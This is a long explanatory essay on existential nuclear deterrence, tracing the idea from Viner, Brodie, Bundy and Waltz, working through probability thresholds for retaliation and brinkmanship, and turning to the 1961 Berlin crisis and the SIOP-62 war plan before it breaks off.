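# Existential deterrence: does any chance of nuclear retaliation suffice, and could the same logic hold for AI?

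## What does existential deterrence claim?

Existential deterrence is the claim that nuclear weapons deter attack simply by existing. On this view, a rational leader will not attack a nuclear-armed state if that state might retaliate with even one weapon, whatever the balance of forces. "Existential" refers to the existence of the weapons, not to a threat to human survival. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, named the idea in the early 1980s, though parts of it go back to 1945.

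To deter people is to frighten them out of doing something. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) contrasted deterrence with defence. A state can discourage an attack by building defences so strong that the attack looks hopeless, as France meant to do with the Maginot Line, or by threatening punishment that would outweigh any gain. Many writers call these deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment, but Waltz used "deterrence" only for punishment. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on punishment, since a country that cannot stop incoming missiles may still be able to make the attacker regret launching them.

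Whether a state can retaliate depends on what it has left after the attack. A first strike is a nuclear attack that opens the exchange, and a disarming first strike aims to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before it can use them. A state has a second-strike capability if it could absorb a first strike and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A counterforce strategy targets the enemy's weapons and command rather than its cities. One reason to adopt it is damage limitation, which means reducing the harm the enemy can do by destroying its weapons before they are launched.

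In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, used a standard called assured destruction to judge how much retaliatory force was enough. The surviving American forces had to be certain to destroy a set, large share of Soviet people and industry. Minimum deterrence is a policy of keeping only the few weapons thought enough to deter an attack. Its advocates usually name a figure. *Minimum Deterrence Promise of Effectiveness*, a critical study, cites one proposal for no more than a few hundred survivable weapons, and Wiitala, in *Challenging Minimum Deterrence*, describes another that would leave the United States with 311. Existential deterrence is a claim about how leaders behave, not a policy, though people often cite it in support of small arsenals.

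### From Viner and Brodie to Bundy

Six weeks after Hiroshima, scientists, economists and officials met in Chicago to discuss the control of atomic energy, as the historian Theodore Draper recounted in a 1983 lecture later printed in The New York Review of Books. The economist Jacob Viner wrote a memorandum for the meeting in which he called the bomb "a war deterrent", because retaliation in equal terms was unavoidable. Only the United States had the bomb at the time, but Viner did not expect that to last. Bernard Brodie, a specialist in naval history and a former student of Viner's, also spoke. In a 1946 book, Brodie wrote that the United States had so far kept armed forces mainly to win wars, but that from then on their "chief purpose must be to avert them."

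Viner was thinking of two powers that could do each other equal harm. By the late 1950s Brodie had gone further, arguing in *Strategy in the Missile Age*, as Wiitala recounts, that an admittedly inferior force might now deter far better than an inferior force ever had. He tied this to what he called basic deterrence, the deterrence of a direct nuclear attack on the United States. Nobody would doubt that a country would respond to such an attack with everything it had.

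In his 1969 article "To Cap the Volcano", Bundy, who had worked beside two presidents, described an "enormous gulf" between what political leaders really thought about nuclear weapons and what analysts assumed when they calculated advantage in simulated wars. He thought analysts who could speak of tens of millions of deaths as "acceptable" damage lived in an unreal world. Real leaders, he wrote, would see in advance that a decision that brought "even one hydrogen bomb on one city of one's own country" was a catastrophic blunder. *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence* (Boyd, 2016) opens with this passage but notes that twenty years later each superpower still deployed more than 10,000 strategic weapons. Bundy's account is good evidence of how the presidents he served saw the matter, but much weaker evidence about leaders elsewhere.

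Bundy introduced the name in "The Bishops and the Bomb", published in The New York Review of Books in June 1983. The article reviewed a pastoral letter on war and peace from the American Catholic bishops and a presidential commission's report on strategic forces. He called this kind of deterrence "existential" to distinguish it from anything that depends on strategic theory or declared policy. In his account, the deterrent is uncertainty about what could happen once nuclear war begins.

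A year later he developed the argument in a chapter called "Existential Deterrence and Its Consequences". *Conflicting Conceptions of Deterrence* (Shue, 1985) lists the chapter as a reply to the strategists Fred Iklé and Albert Wohlstetter. Iklé had argued in 1973 for accurate weapons that would destroy the enemy's military, industrial and transport assets, rather than "the killing of vast millions". But if the mere possibility of nuclear war already deters, choosing targets more carefully can add little deterrence.

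Bundy did draw some conclusions about the choice of forces, mainly that weapons must be able to survive an attack. Partisan Review (1983) reported that he had applied this test of "survivability" to the MX, a large American land-based missile with several warheads, and judged that it failed. He wrote in *Danger and Survival* that the "fixed MIRVed ICBM is a good killer but not a good survivor." (A MIRVed missile carries several warheads, each of which can hit a different target.) Such a missile in a known silo is both highly threatening and vulnerable, so in a crisis each side has a reason to fire first.

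Stanley Hoffmann, who reviewed Bundy's book for The New York Review of Books in 1989, described its other recommendations. Bundy favoured spending on forces, and above all on command systems, that could withstand repeated strikes. He saw no value in marginal advantages beyond that, because two arsenals can differ widely and still count as equal. He wanted a modest arsenal of accurate, low-yield, single-warhead weapons. He thought the reply to a small nuclear attack should be smaller still, or not nuclear at all.

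Bundy also allowed exceptions, which later users of the phrase tend to omit. As Hoffmann's review points out, he accepted that a state might run the nuclear risk in despair, if the alternative was a disastrous conventional defeat, or if it had a good chance of disarming its enemy. He thought neither situation had arisen between the superpowers, since each had taken care not to drive the other to despair and neither could believe a disarming strike would work. He also conceded that American superiority may have stiffened American resolve over Berlin, and that a government's belief in its own inferiority can have dangerous effects even when the inferiority makes no military difference.

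### Waltz's version

Waltz reached a similar position two years before Bundy coined the term. Waltz was writing about the spread of nuclear weapons to new states, so he needed to show that a small, crude force could deter a large one.

Waltz began with an old puzzle about credibility. Once deterrence has failed, the victim of an attack gains nothing by destroying the attacker's cities and may bring more warheads down on its own. A ruthless aggressor could therefore strike in the hope that the victim would reason this through and hold back. Waltz thought that strategists who worried about this should have focused on the attacker's decision instead of the victim's. In a conventional war, a country can sensibly attack if it will probably succeed, because its losses would be limited even if it were defeated. Against a nuclear-armed state, it would have to be sure of success, so believing that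 the victim *may* retaliate is enough to deter it. As he put it, "Uncertainty of response, not certainty, is required for deterrence".

The same reasoning applies to the survival of the weapons. To disarm even a small nuclear power, an attacker must be confident that it knows how many warheads there are and where they are, and that nobody will move or fire them first. In Waltz's example, Egypt could not tell whether Israel had zero, ten or twenty warheads. A poor state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its neighbours guess at a higher number. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised that an air strike would destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not promise to destroy them all.

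Waltz argued that "a low probability of carrying a highly destructive attack home is sufficient for deterrence." His hardest case was China facing the Soviet Union. In 1979, one analyst had estimated that China had 120 to 160 missiles of doubtful reliability and 80 obsolete bombers, and that the Soviet Union had located virtually all of them. Waltz replied that "virtually" was not good enough, because a few missiles might still hit Soviet cities. He thought no political aim was worth the possible loss of Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk, and perhaps Moscow later.

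In the next, less famous sentence of his paper, Waltz says that a force of some minimum capability is still necessary, though nobody can specify that minimum precisely. He also set three conditions for a deterrent force: part of it must appear able to survive an attack and strike back, its survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm, and it must not be liable to accidental or unauthorized use.

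He was confident about how Soviet leaders would see the matter ("surely Russian leaders reason the other way around"), but he deduced this from their situation and offered no Soviet documents as evidence. Payne (2020), a critic, groups Waltz with Brodie, Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis under the "easy deterrence" narrative.

### The contrast with assured destruction

By Waltz's account, McNamara's standard for unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union was, at various times, the loss of a fifth to a fourth of its population and half to two-thirds of its industrial capacity. The United States had to be able to inflict this after absorbing a Soviet first strike. Roger Barnett, who prefers the older standard, adds in *What Deters?* (2001) that for deterrence to be reliable, the enemy's prospect of certain loss had to be high.

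Existential deterrence relaxes the standard in two ways. The damage can be far smaller, perhaps one city, and the attacker need not be certain of suffering it. Waltz called the American estimates of what deterrence requires "absurdly high". Each change needs its own defence, because a leader might be deterred by the certain loss of one city but not by a slight chance of it. A leader might also accept the certain loss of one city but be deterred by a slight chance of losing everything.

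It is hard to tell from the Cold War record which of the two standards is right, because for most of that period each superpower could be nearly certain that a first strike would bring massive retaliation. Believers in assured destruction and followers of Bundy would both predict restraint under those conditions. The informative cases are those in which the weaker side's retaliation was doubtful or would have been small.

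### Three claims under one name

Writers on the subject often run together three propositions that need different evidence:

(a) A possible nuclear reply deters a deliberate nuclear attack on the homeland.

(b) Beyond a small force, numbers and targeting make no difference.

(c) A possible reply also cancels the stronger side's power to coerce.

The homeland claim, (a), is the narrowest, and Brodie's basic deterrence is much the same. It covers only a leader's deliberate decisions, not accidents or unauthorized launches. It also doesn't mean that deterrence can be taken for granted. Draper warned in his lecture that nothing could be more dangerous than doing so, and he quoted a late remark by Brodie that deterrence works well partly because of "the lurking fear" that it might fail in some great crisis.

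Brodie, for example, accepted (a) but rejected (b). Wiitala lists his four reasons for thinking a minimum force too small. First, even a modest retaliation might require a large initial force. Second, the enemy might be highly motivated to destroy the United States. Third, if deterrence failed, the United States would want enough weapons to fight a total war effectively. Fourth, Brodie wanted to keep open the option of an American first strike. Only the first two reasons concern whether the enemy would be deterred from attacking the United States. The other two concern what else a government may want its weapons for, so arguments about deterring attack cannot refute them.

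Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of nuclear strategy, targeted (b) in his 1988 review essay "I Exist; Therefore I Deter". In the passage that Barnett quotes, Freedman called the argument "immensely seductive". It reduces the choice of forces to a few negative tests: they should not be vulnerable, provocative, harmful to arms control or prone to accidental detonation. According to the argument, once a force passes these tests, it does not matter what weapons a government buys, where or in what numbers it deploys them, or what it aims them at. The argument is appealing because, if it is right, most of the disputes of the nuclear age were over choices that did not matter.

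However, the tests depend partly on a force's size and location, which are supposed not to matter, because both affect whether it is vulnerable. A government that passes every test still has to decide what it would do if attacked. Freedman addressed that difficulty in a later book, *Deterrence*, which Wiitala quotes. He held that denial is in principle more reliable than punishment, because a state that has to carry out a threat of denial keeps control of the outcome, whereas a punished enemy still decides "how much more to take". Barnett objects that other governments may not share the American threshold of pain, and that existential deterrence does not provide for extended deterrence, the threat to retaliate on behalf of an ally.

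Claim (c) concerns bargaining rather than attack. Compellence means using a threat to make an opponent act or give something up. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) distinguishes the belief that superiority can compel from simple deterrence, which only discourages an action. Waltz accepted most of (c). He held that the balance of strategic forces affects neither the danger nor whose will is stronger, and that nuclear weapons are poor instruments of blackmail. He made exceptions for a state with a nuclear monopoly and for one that had already committed troops and taken casualties in a conventional war. Boyd goes further and suggests that a state able to set off one bomb in an American city may be immune to American nuclear coercion.

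This does not follow from (a) alone. A leader who would never order a first strike may still frighten an opponent who is unsure of that, or may let a crisis grow more dangerous, expecting the other side to back down first.

### "It exists", "it might survive", "it would be enough"

Even the homeland claim contains several steps. The weapons must exist, which is a fact about the arsenal. The attacker must judge that at least one might survive its first strike, and its doubt about destroying them all is called first-strike uncertainty. Whether one weapon would be enough to deter the attack depends on what the attacking leader values. A surviving weapon also does damage only if someone decides to fire it and it gets through.

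The steps can fail separately. For example, a country might have ten bombers but lose them all to a single missile if they are parked at one known airfield. In the 1950s the journalist Richard Rovere wrote that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would make aggression a folly even for an enemy with ten thousand warheads. Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* answered that the ten bombs would probably never reach their targets. Rovere had assumed that having the bombs meant being able to deliver them. Barnett also makes the claim stronger than it needs to be. He describes attackers as convinced that at least one weapon *would* land on their soil, while Waltz required only that they believe one might.

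Neither Bundy nor Waltz thought the first step was sufficient, although the name "existential" suggests that it is. Both relied on the attacker's doubt about survival and on the belief that even very little damage would be too much. Waltz said the probability of that damage could be low but did not say how low.

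## How large must the chance of retaliation be?

Waltz thought a "low probability" of retaliation was enough to deter an attack. A short calculation can estimate how low that probability can be, but the answer depends heavily on whether the attacker thinks waiting is safe.

### The break-even chance

Suppose a leader is considering a disarming first strike. If no weapon comes back, the attacker gains G. If the victim retaliates, the attacker loses L. Both figures compare the outcome with waiting, which counts as zero. If p is the chance of retaliation, the expected value of attacking is (1 − p)G − pL, and this is positive only when

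p < G/(G + L)

If the loss is 99 times the gain (G = 1, L = 99), attacking has a positive expected value only when the chance of retaliation is below 1%. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 10%.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling derived the same threshold for threats in general. He wrote it as 1/(1 + X), where X is the loss divided by the gain. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) uses the threshold to study alliances that would have to vote on whether to retaliate.

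G and L measure how much a leader cares about each outcome, not the amount of territory or the number of deaths. American officials estimated casualties in 1961, for example, but to get L from such an estimate, a leader must decide how heavily the deaths weigh against the gain. Given that judgement, the formula gives how likely retaliation must be to deter the leader, and for any finite loss, some chance of retaliation is too small.

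### When waiting is dangerous too

So far, waiting has been safe. In a crisis, a leader may doubt that it is. Let q be the chance that the enemy will strike first if the leader waits, and assume for simplicity that such a strike would cost the same L as retaliation. Waiting is then worth −qL instead of zero, and the attack pays when

p < (G + qL)/(G + L)

With G = 1, L = 99 and a 20% chance of an enemy strike, waiting has an expected value of −19.8. This raises the break-even chance of retaliation from 1% to 20.8%. If waiting were safe, the prize would have to be 26 times as large to raise it that much.

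This is why fear of attack is the weak point of existential deterrence. Few political prizes could become 26 times more valuable in a week, but a leader's estimate of the danger could easily rise from almost nothing to 20%. The horror of nuclear war restrains leaders who feel safe, but those who expect an attack face that horror whether they strike or wait, and will tend to choose whichever seems less likely to lead to it. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, a paper for the RAND Corporation (a research institute that advised the US military), Ellsberg (1960) framed the problem as a choice each side makes between striking and waiting. The important figure is the probability of an enemy strike at which a leader would be indifferent between the two.

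The pressure to strike first grows if an enemy first strike would do more damage than retaliation, as it probably would, since the enemy would attack with an intact force. Suppose the damage would be 198 instead of 99. If a state sees a 20% chance of being attacked, the break-even chance of retaliation then rises to about 41%. Once the perceived chance of attack exceeds 50%, striking first is the better choice even if retaliation is certain. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, first published in 1989, Powell (2014) describes how a preemptive strike may look like the least of evils if there is an advantage in going first and war seems likely enough. Powell also studied games that remain completely stable despite such advantages, so an advantage in striking first does not by itself produce a war.

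The political scientist Branislav Slantchev takes a more comforting view in his lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014). He argues that once both sides can retaliate massively, neither has a reason to strike first, because it would suffer terribly even if its strike succeeded. The formula supports this if retaliation is certain and would be as bad as an enemy first strike. In that case, a side could not justify attacking unless it was certain that the enemy would otherwise strike first. But the argument fails under the formula if striking first would spare the attacker a good deal of damage.

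A 1% chance of enemy attack each year adds up to about 20% over 22 years. The argument for preventive attack works in roughly this way. Slantchev recounts that some Americans made this argument early in the nuclear age, saying that war with the Soviet Union was inevitable and that it was better to fight while the United States was ahead. The idea never got far, in his view mainly because a democracy would find it very hard to begin a nuclear war in cold blood. The growing Soviet arsenal then weakened the case further.

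The enemy makes the same calculation, so each side's fear depends partly on the other's. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling asked whether such fears could multiply between two rational players.

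In the simplest version of Schelling's game, fear of the other side's fear did not add to the risk of attack. Schelling gave each side a known probability of attacking when it should not, through madness or error. He valued peace at 1 for each side and a successful surprise attack at 0.5. Both sides then chose peace as long as neither probability exceeded 50%. If either did, one side had reason to attack, the other knew it, and both attacked.

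Warning systems changed the result, because a frightened government accepts weaker evidence that an attack is under way and so is more likely to launch on a false alarm. Its enemy then has more to fear and may do the same. The danger can rise on both sides this way even if neither government wants war.

It can therefore make sense for a state to protect its enemy's weapons as well as its own. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. Slantchev thinks the United States could still hope to disarm a state with a small arsenal, such as North Korea, so fear of preemption might turn a crisis between them into war. He suggests that this may partly explain why North Korea long insisted on a formal American promise not to attack.

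### Calling the loss infinite

The claim that any chance of retaliation deters could still hold if nuclear destruction is too terrible to weigh against any gain. If L is infinite, G/(G + L) is zero. Luebkemeier (2025) comes close to this position, writing that even a minuscule probability of nuclear war "would entail a suicidal risk".

The argument works only if waiting is perfectly safe. As L grows without limit, the break-even chance for a frightened leader, (G + qL)/(G + L), approaches q rather than zero. If L is infinite, striking and waiting both have an infinite expected loss, so the leader can only compare the chances. A leader who considered nuclear war infinitely bad and saw a 20% chance of being attacked would still strike if he thought the chance of retaliation was below 20%. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, found something similar in a model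 of a race to build artificial general intelligence. In that model, if a catastrophe would harm the side that waits and the side that acts equally, its size does not affect the decision.

Treating nuclear war as an infinite loss would also rule out too much. Keeping nuclear weapons on alert always carries some risk that an accident or false alarm will lead to war. Slantchev mentions about 40 known accidents involving nuclear weapons, including a plane crash in North Carolina in which all but one of a bomb's safety systems failed. He thinks war is unlikely to start this way, but even a small chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss. A leader who reasoned like this could not keep weapons on alert merely for convenience, prestige or bargaining power.

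A defender of the argument could reply that governments keep weapons on alert because they think the enemy would otherwise be more likely to attack, so they accept one risk to reduce the total. This is a fair reply about alerts, but it does not explain how leaders behave in crises. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg's conclusion that leading officials in the Cuban missile crisis were willing to accept some risk of nuclear war and consciously used it to influence Soviet choices. These officials could have lowered the immediate danger by letting the missiles stay in Cuba.

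The loss is therefore very large but finite, and some chances of retaliation are small enough to accept. But an attacker might never know that it was facing one. Martin Hellman, in a study by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, argues that estimates of how often nuclear deterrence will fail are useful even if they are right only to within one or two orders of magnitude. An attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation is unlikely to be much more accurate. If a leader's break-even chance is 1% and advisers put the risk at 0.1%, the true risk would be at the break-even point if they were too low by one order of magnitude. This argument is more modest than the one from infinite loss, and better, but it still assumes that the leader does not expect to be attacked.

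### From weapons to a chance

How big a chance does an arsenal of a given size create? Suppose the victim has N weapons. Each has a chance s of surviving the strike and, if someone fires it, a chance a of reaching its target. A single weapon therefore gets through with probability sa. If the weapons fail independently of one another, the chance that none gets through is (1 − sa)^N. Finally, let r be the chance that someone orders retaliation. The chance that at least one weapon lands is

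p = r[1 − (1 − sa)^N]

If an attacker is 99% sure of destroying each weapon (s = 0.01), and a = 0.7 and r = 0.8, then 20 weapons give about a 10% chance of retaliation and 100 give about 40%. Two weapons would be enough to deter an attacker whose break-even chance is 1%. Deterring the frightened attacker, whose break-even chance is about 21%, would take 43.

These figures are surprisingly high because the small chances of failing to destroy each weapon accumulate. An attacker who is 99% sure of destroying each of 100 weapons has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. This is the strongest arithmetical point in favour of existential deterrence, but it assumes that the chance of destroying one weapon doesn't depend on whether the others are destroyed.

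In practice, many weapons can be lost for the same reason, for example because the attacker has broken the victim's codes or the victim keeps all its bombers at one airfield. In the extreme case, either all 100 weapons survive or none do. Each weapon still has a 1% chance of surviving, but the chance that any survive is now also 1%. The chance of retaliation falls from 40% to 0.8%, which is low enough that even the calm attacker expects to gain from attacking.

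| Victim's force (s = 0.01, a = 0.7, r = 0.8) | Chance that at least one weapon lands |
|---|---|
| 20 weapons, failing independently | 10% |
| 100 weapons, failing independently | 40% |
| 100 weapons at five bases, each base surviving or perishing as a whole | 4% |
| 100 weapons, all surviving or perishing together | 0.8% |
| The same 100, plus a 5% chance of one hidden weapon elsewhere | 3.6% |

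The number of separate things that must go right for the attacker matters more than the number of weapons. American doctrine followed this principle. As Slantchev explains, it required bombers, land-based missiles and submarine-launched missiles each to be able to destroy the Soviet Union without the other two.

Correlation also changes how bad retaliation would be. If weapons fail independently, the attacker would most likely face one or two. If they survive or fail together, about 70 of the 100 would land whenever the force survives. The average number landing is the same in both cases, so an attacker who considers 70 explosions 70 times as bad as one has just as much to fear. Correlation weakens deterrence most when the attacker considers one explosion about as bad as 70, which is close to what existential deterrence assumes.

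The possibility of hidden weapons raises the chance of retaliation. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 5% chance that the victim has one weapon missing from the target list. That weapon would survive the strike, so with the same values of a and r, the chance of retaliation is 2.8% even if the strike is sure to destroy every known weapon. Waltz's example of Egypt guessing at the size of Israel's arsenal depends on this kind of doubt about how many weapons the victim has.

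However, the attacker must suspect that the weapon exists. Slantchev writes that in 1962 the Kennedy administration planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing that many Soviet nuclear missiles there were operational or that local commanders could fire them. Both facts made an invasion far more dangerous, but they did nothing to deter it because Washington did not know them. But Schelling pointed out that the evidence needed to prove a capability may help the enemy defeat it, for example by showing where the forces are.

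### Would the victim retaliate?

The formula multiplies everything by r, the chance that someone orders retaliation. The old puzzle about credibility that Waltz took up, which Powell calls the fundamental credibility problem of nuclear deterrence, is about r. If the attacker is certain that the victim will hold back, r is zero, and so is the chance of retaliation, no matter how many weapons survive.

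Waltz answered that no attacker could be certain of this, and the arithmetic partly supports him. With the 100 independent weapons described above, r need only exceed 2% to keep the chance of retaliation above 1%. With 20 weapons, it must exceed about 8%. In either case, an attacker would have to be more than 90% sure that a country it had just bombed would do nothing. If the attacker is frightened and the chance of retaliation must stay above 21%, the country with 100 weapons needs r to be at least 41%, and the country with 20 would fall short even if r were 100%.

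Some argue that retaliation could be rational after all. If a policy of retaliating was worth adopting, they say, it is worth carrying out, because a government that would abandon the policy when the time came never really had it. But the leader who has to give the order gets none of the benefit, because the policy was meant to prevent an attack that has already taken place. Deterrence depends less on whether retaliation is rational than on whether the attacker thinks it possible, and people retaliate out of anger or duty whether or not it does them any good.

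A government can also take the choice away from the person who might hesitate, for example by delegating it. If war could cut off a distant base, the government may authorize the base's commander to fire without further orders, as Slantchev says Soviet commanders in Cuba could in 1962. A strike on the capital would then not rule out retaliation, and a commander under fire may not reason like a head of government. Slantchev also says that during the same crisis, American officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them independently, and their superiors found out only afterwards.

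Another method is an automatic response. Schelling imagined a black box that would start a war by chance, with nobody able to stop it until the enemy complied. He noted that the more automatic such a device is, the less reason the enemy has to test its owner's nerve. An automatic system brings r close to 1, which makes a great difference if the attacker would otherwise expect no reply. But if r is already 0.8, the chance of retaliation with 20 independent weapons rises only from 10% to 13%.

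Either method raises the risk of firing by mistake. Aambø's model of voting shows this trade-off. Suppose each member of a four-member alliance has an 80% chance of voting to retaliate after a real attack and a 10% chance after a false alarm. If one vote is enough, the alliance almost always answers a real attack, but it also fires on 34% of false alarms. If all four must agree, it almost never fires by mistake, but it answers only 41% of real attacks. If three must agree, it answers 82% of real attacks and fires on 0.4% of false alarms. In Aambø's own simulations of four-member alliances, equal votes did best, a majority was usually the best threshold, and giving one member the whole decision did worst. He assumes that members judge independently, which he admits is highly unlikely because allies share intelligence and influence one another. Safeguards within a single country involve the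 same trade-off. Slantchev describes so many checks on an American launch that he writes one might be forgiven for doubting whether the system could retaliate at all.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

It is much harder to believe that a country would deliberately retaliate against anything less than an attack on its homeland. American strategists of the late 1950s had West Berlin in mind. NATO had no means of holding the city, and an American nuclear response might have meant national suicide, according to the nuclear policy website Arms Control Wonk (2017). Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of war instead of war itself.

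He began with the size of the threat. Suppose a defender gains 1 if a threat works and loses 99 if it has to carry it out, and the opponent faces the same stakes. Suppose also that the threat has a 5% chance of failing whatever its size, perhaps because the opponent misunderstands it. Threatening certain war then has an expected value of −4. But the opponent will back down at any chance of war above 1%, so threatening a 2% chance would work just as well and has an expected value of about 0.85. In this example, any threatened chance between 1% and 19% is large enough to deter and small enough to be worth the risk.

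A government cannot create a chance of retaliation just by saying that it "may" retaliate. Schelling thought that a government that says this admits it still controls the decision, so its opponent can guess that it will decide against war. The uncertainty has to come from something the government does not fully control. He summarized such a threat as "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure."

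Waltz relied on a different uncertainty, in which the attacker does not know what the victim will choose to do. Schelling's opponent may know that nobody wants a war and still fear that one will start. Waltz's version is plausible after a massive nuclear attack, when nobody can say how the victim will behave. Schelling's is more convincing for a dispute over access to a city.

The loss of control could come from false alarms, misread signals, panic or officers who exceed their orders. Schelling added that even a sober government makes decisions imperfectly, and its choice in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room and which studies are ready. He compared the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper as one moves down it, where anyone may slip, rather than a cliff from which one must choose to jump. Because any small war in Europe might grow, the prospect of one could deter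 the Soviet Union even if NATO expected to lose it.

Compellence needs a risk that continues until the opponent gives in. A threat to overturn a rowing boat and drown everyone aboard is not believable, but a threat to keep rocking it, at the risk of overturning it, is. The risk has to be low enough for the threatener to bear while waiting. Schelling's example is a 1% chance of disaster for each week that the enemy refuses to comply. The cumulative chance of disaster would be nearly 10% after ten weeks and about 41% after a year.

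Powell turned these ideas into a model of brinkmanship. He defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike it would run to prevail. This is the same kind of threshold as G/(G + L), with backing down in place of waiting. Resolve rises with what the state would gain by winning and lose by giving way, and it falls as the possible catastrophe gets worse. If both states knew which was more resolute, the less resolute one would never start a crisis, because it would run risks and then have to back down anyway. Crises happen when each thinks it is probably the more resolute. Both may then raise the risk reluctantly, a step at a time, until one gives way or events get out of control. Powell stresses the reluctance because critics had taken brinkmanship to mean an eagerness to run risks.

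Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, conceded that standard models like these give the military balance almost no role, largely by assumption. In his revised model, using more force improves a state's prospects but raises the risk of escalation. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. *Threading the Needle* (2025) applies the same trade-off to conventional threats against nuclear-armed states, and argues that such a threat needs a military option that can succeed within the escalation limits the challenger has set.

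Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, finds that a risk of accidental escalation can help or harm deterrence. In his model, evenly matched armies fight longer wars, which give more opportunity for nuclear accidents. This makes war less attractive to the challenger, but also to the defender, who may prefer to give up the disputed territory. When deterrence depends on the defender's willingness to fight, the defender may need larger conventional forces than it would in a world without nuclear weapons. The risk of escalation can also encourage a quick, overwhelming use of force, because a short war leaves less time for accidents. Schram sees this in the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising in 1956.

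### How leaders treat odds

All these models assume that leaders weigh outcomes by their probability. People often weigh them differently, in known ways that can make a leader either easier or harder to deter.

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. In Ellsberg's classic 1961 example, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 balls in unknown proportions, whichever colour they have to bet on. An attacker with this preference would treat an unknown chance of retaliation as worse than a known chance equal to the attacker's best estimate. Ben-Haim argues similarly, without using probabilities, that a planner may pass over the option that looks better if it is far more uncertain than the alternative.

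Ambiguity aversion favours deterrence when striking is more uncertain than waiting, but in a crisis, waiting may be more uncertain. If the generals have a detailed plan with a confident estimate of success, and nobody can say what the enemy will do next week, ambiguity aversion could push a leader towards the strike, even if the estimate is wrong.

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often their present situation. They weigh losses more heavily than equal gains and tend to give small probabilities too much weight. A leader who is content with the present situation should therefore be easier to deter than the simple formula implies, because a 1% chance of losing a city will feel like more than 1%.

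A leader who already expects losses may accept a higher chance of retaliation. When people must choose between a certain loss and a gamble that might either avoid it or make it much worse, they often gamble. Expected value explains part of this. The frightened leader in the earlier example, who expects to lose 19.8 by waiting, will accept a 21% chance of retaliation on expected value alone. Prospect theory predicts that someone facing a large and nearly certain loss may accept a higher chance than expected value justifies. This depends heavily on the reference point from which the leader measures gains and losses. A ruler who still thinks of a lost province as part of the country may see attacking to recover it as avoiding a loss, while everyone else sees it as an attempt at a gain.

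The experiments behind the theory mostly asked people about modest or imaginary sums of money, so they can suggest which way a leader's threshold might move but not how far. Leaders also differ. In the journal International Security, McDermott and a co-author argue that brinkmanship depends on individual tolerance for risk, emotional self-control and resilience. Schelling made a related point about burglars. If their motives vary, a higher chance of arrest will deter more of them, but the available penalties may have no effect on those who steal for fun.

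## What did Kennedy's advisers conclude about a first strike in 1961?

The closest historical test of the homeland claim comes from 1961. The United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union, the two were in a dangerous dispute over Berlin, and American intelligence had just discovered how few Soviet missiles could reach the United States. The records of that autumn are a good place to look for evidence that doubt about a few surviving weapons restrains a superior power.

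The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev set off the Berlin crisis in June by giving the West until December to negotiate a German peace treaty that would make West Berlin a neutral "free city" (Burr 2001, *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*). The Berlin Wall went up in August. American plans for keeping the routes to West Berlin open called for small ground operations, then larger ones, and then general nuclear war if the Soviet army defeated those.

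### Ten to twenty-five missiles

American analysts had expected a much larger Soviet force. According to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the CIA had forecast a year earlier that the Soviet Union would have 150 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961, and the Air Force had forecast 200. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies' new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented and put it at about 50.

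The agencies knew roughly how many missiles there were, but not where they all were. They thought they had good coverage of a little more than half of the territory where the missiles were most likely to be. They had found five confirmed or possible launch complexes, two of them in places they had not previously suspected, and they still suspected four other areas.

Missiles were also the smaller part of the threat to the United States. McNamara's draft memorandum to Kennedy that month, *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967*, listed about 1,000 Soviet medium bombers and 150 heavy ones, including tankers. The medium bombers could reach the United States only through staging bases. The United States had 1,720 bombers and 122 long-range missiles. Western Europe was much more exposed. The September estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250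 to 300, most within range of NATO countries.

### The plan in the drawer

The United States had a single plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on Bundy's White House staff, described it in a memorandum of 5 September, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961). He sent the memorandum to General Maxwell Taylor, the president's military representative.

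The full force under SIOP-62 carried 3,423 weapons for 1,077 aim points in the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. A smaller alert force, with almost 1,500 weapons, could launch at short notice. The plan had 16 options, but they differed only in how many aircraft and missiles had time to get ready. Each covered both military targets and cities, and China would be attacked whether or not it was in the war.

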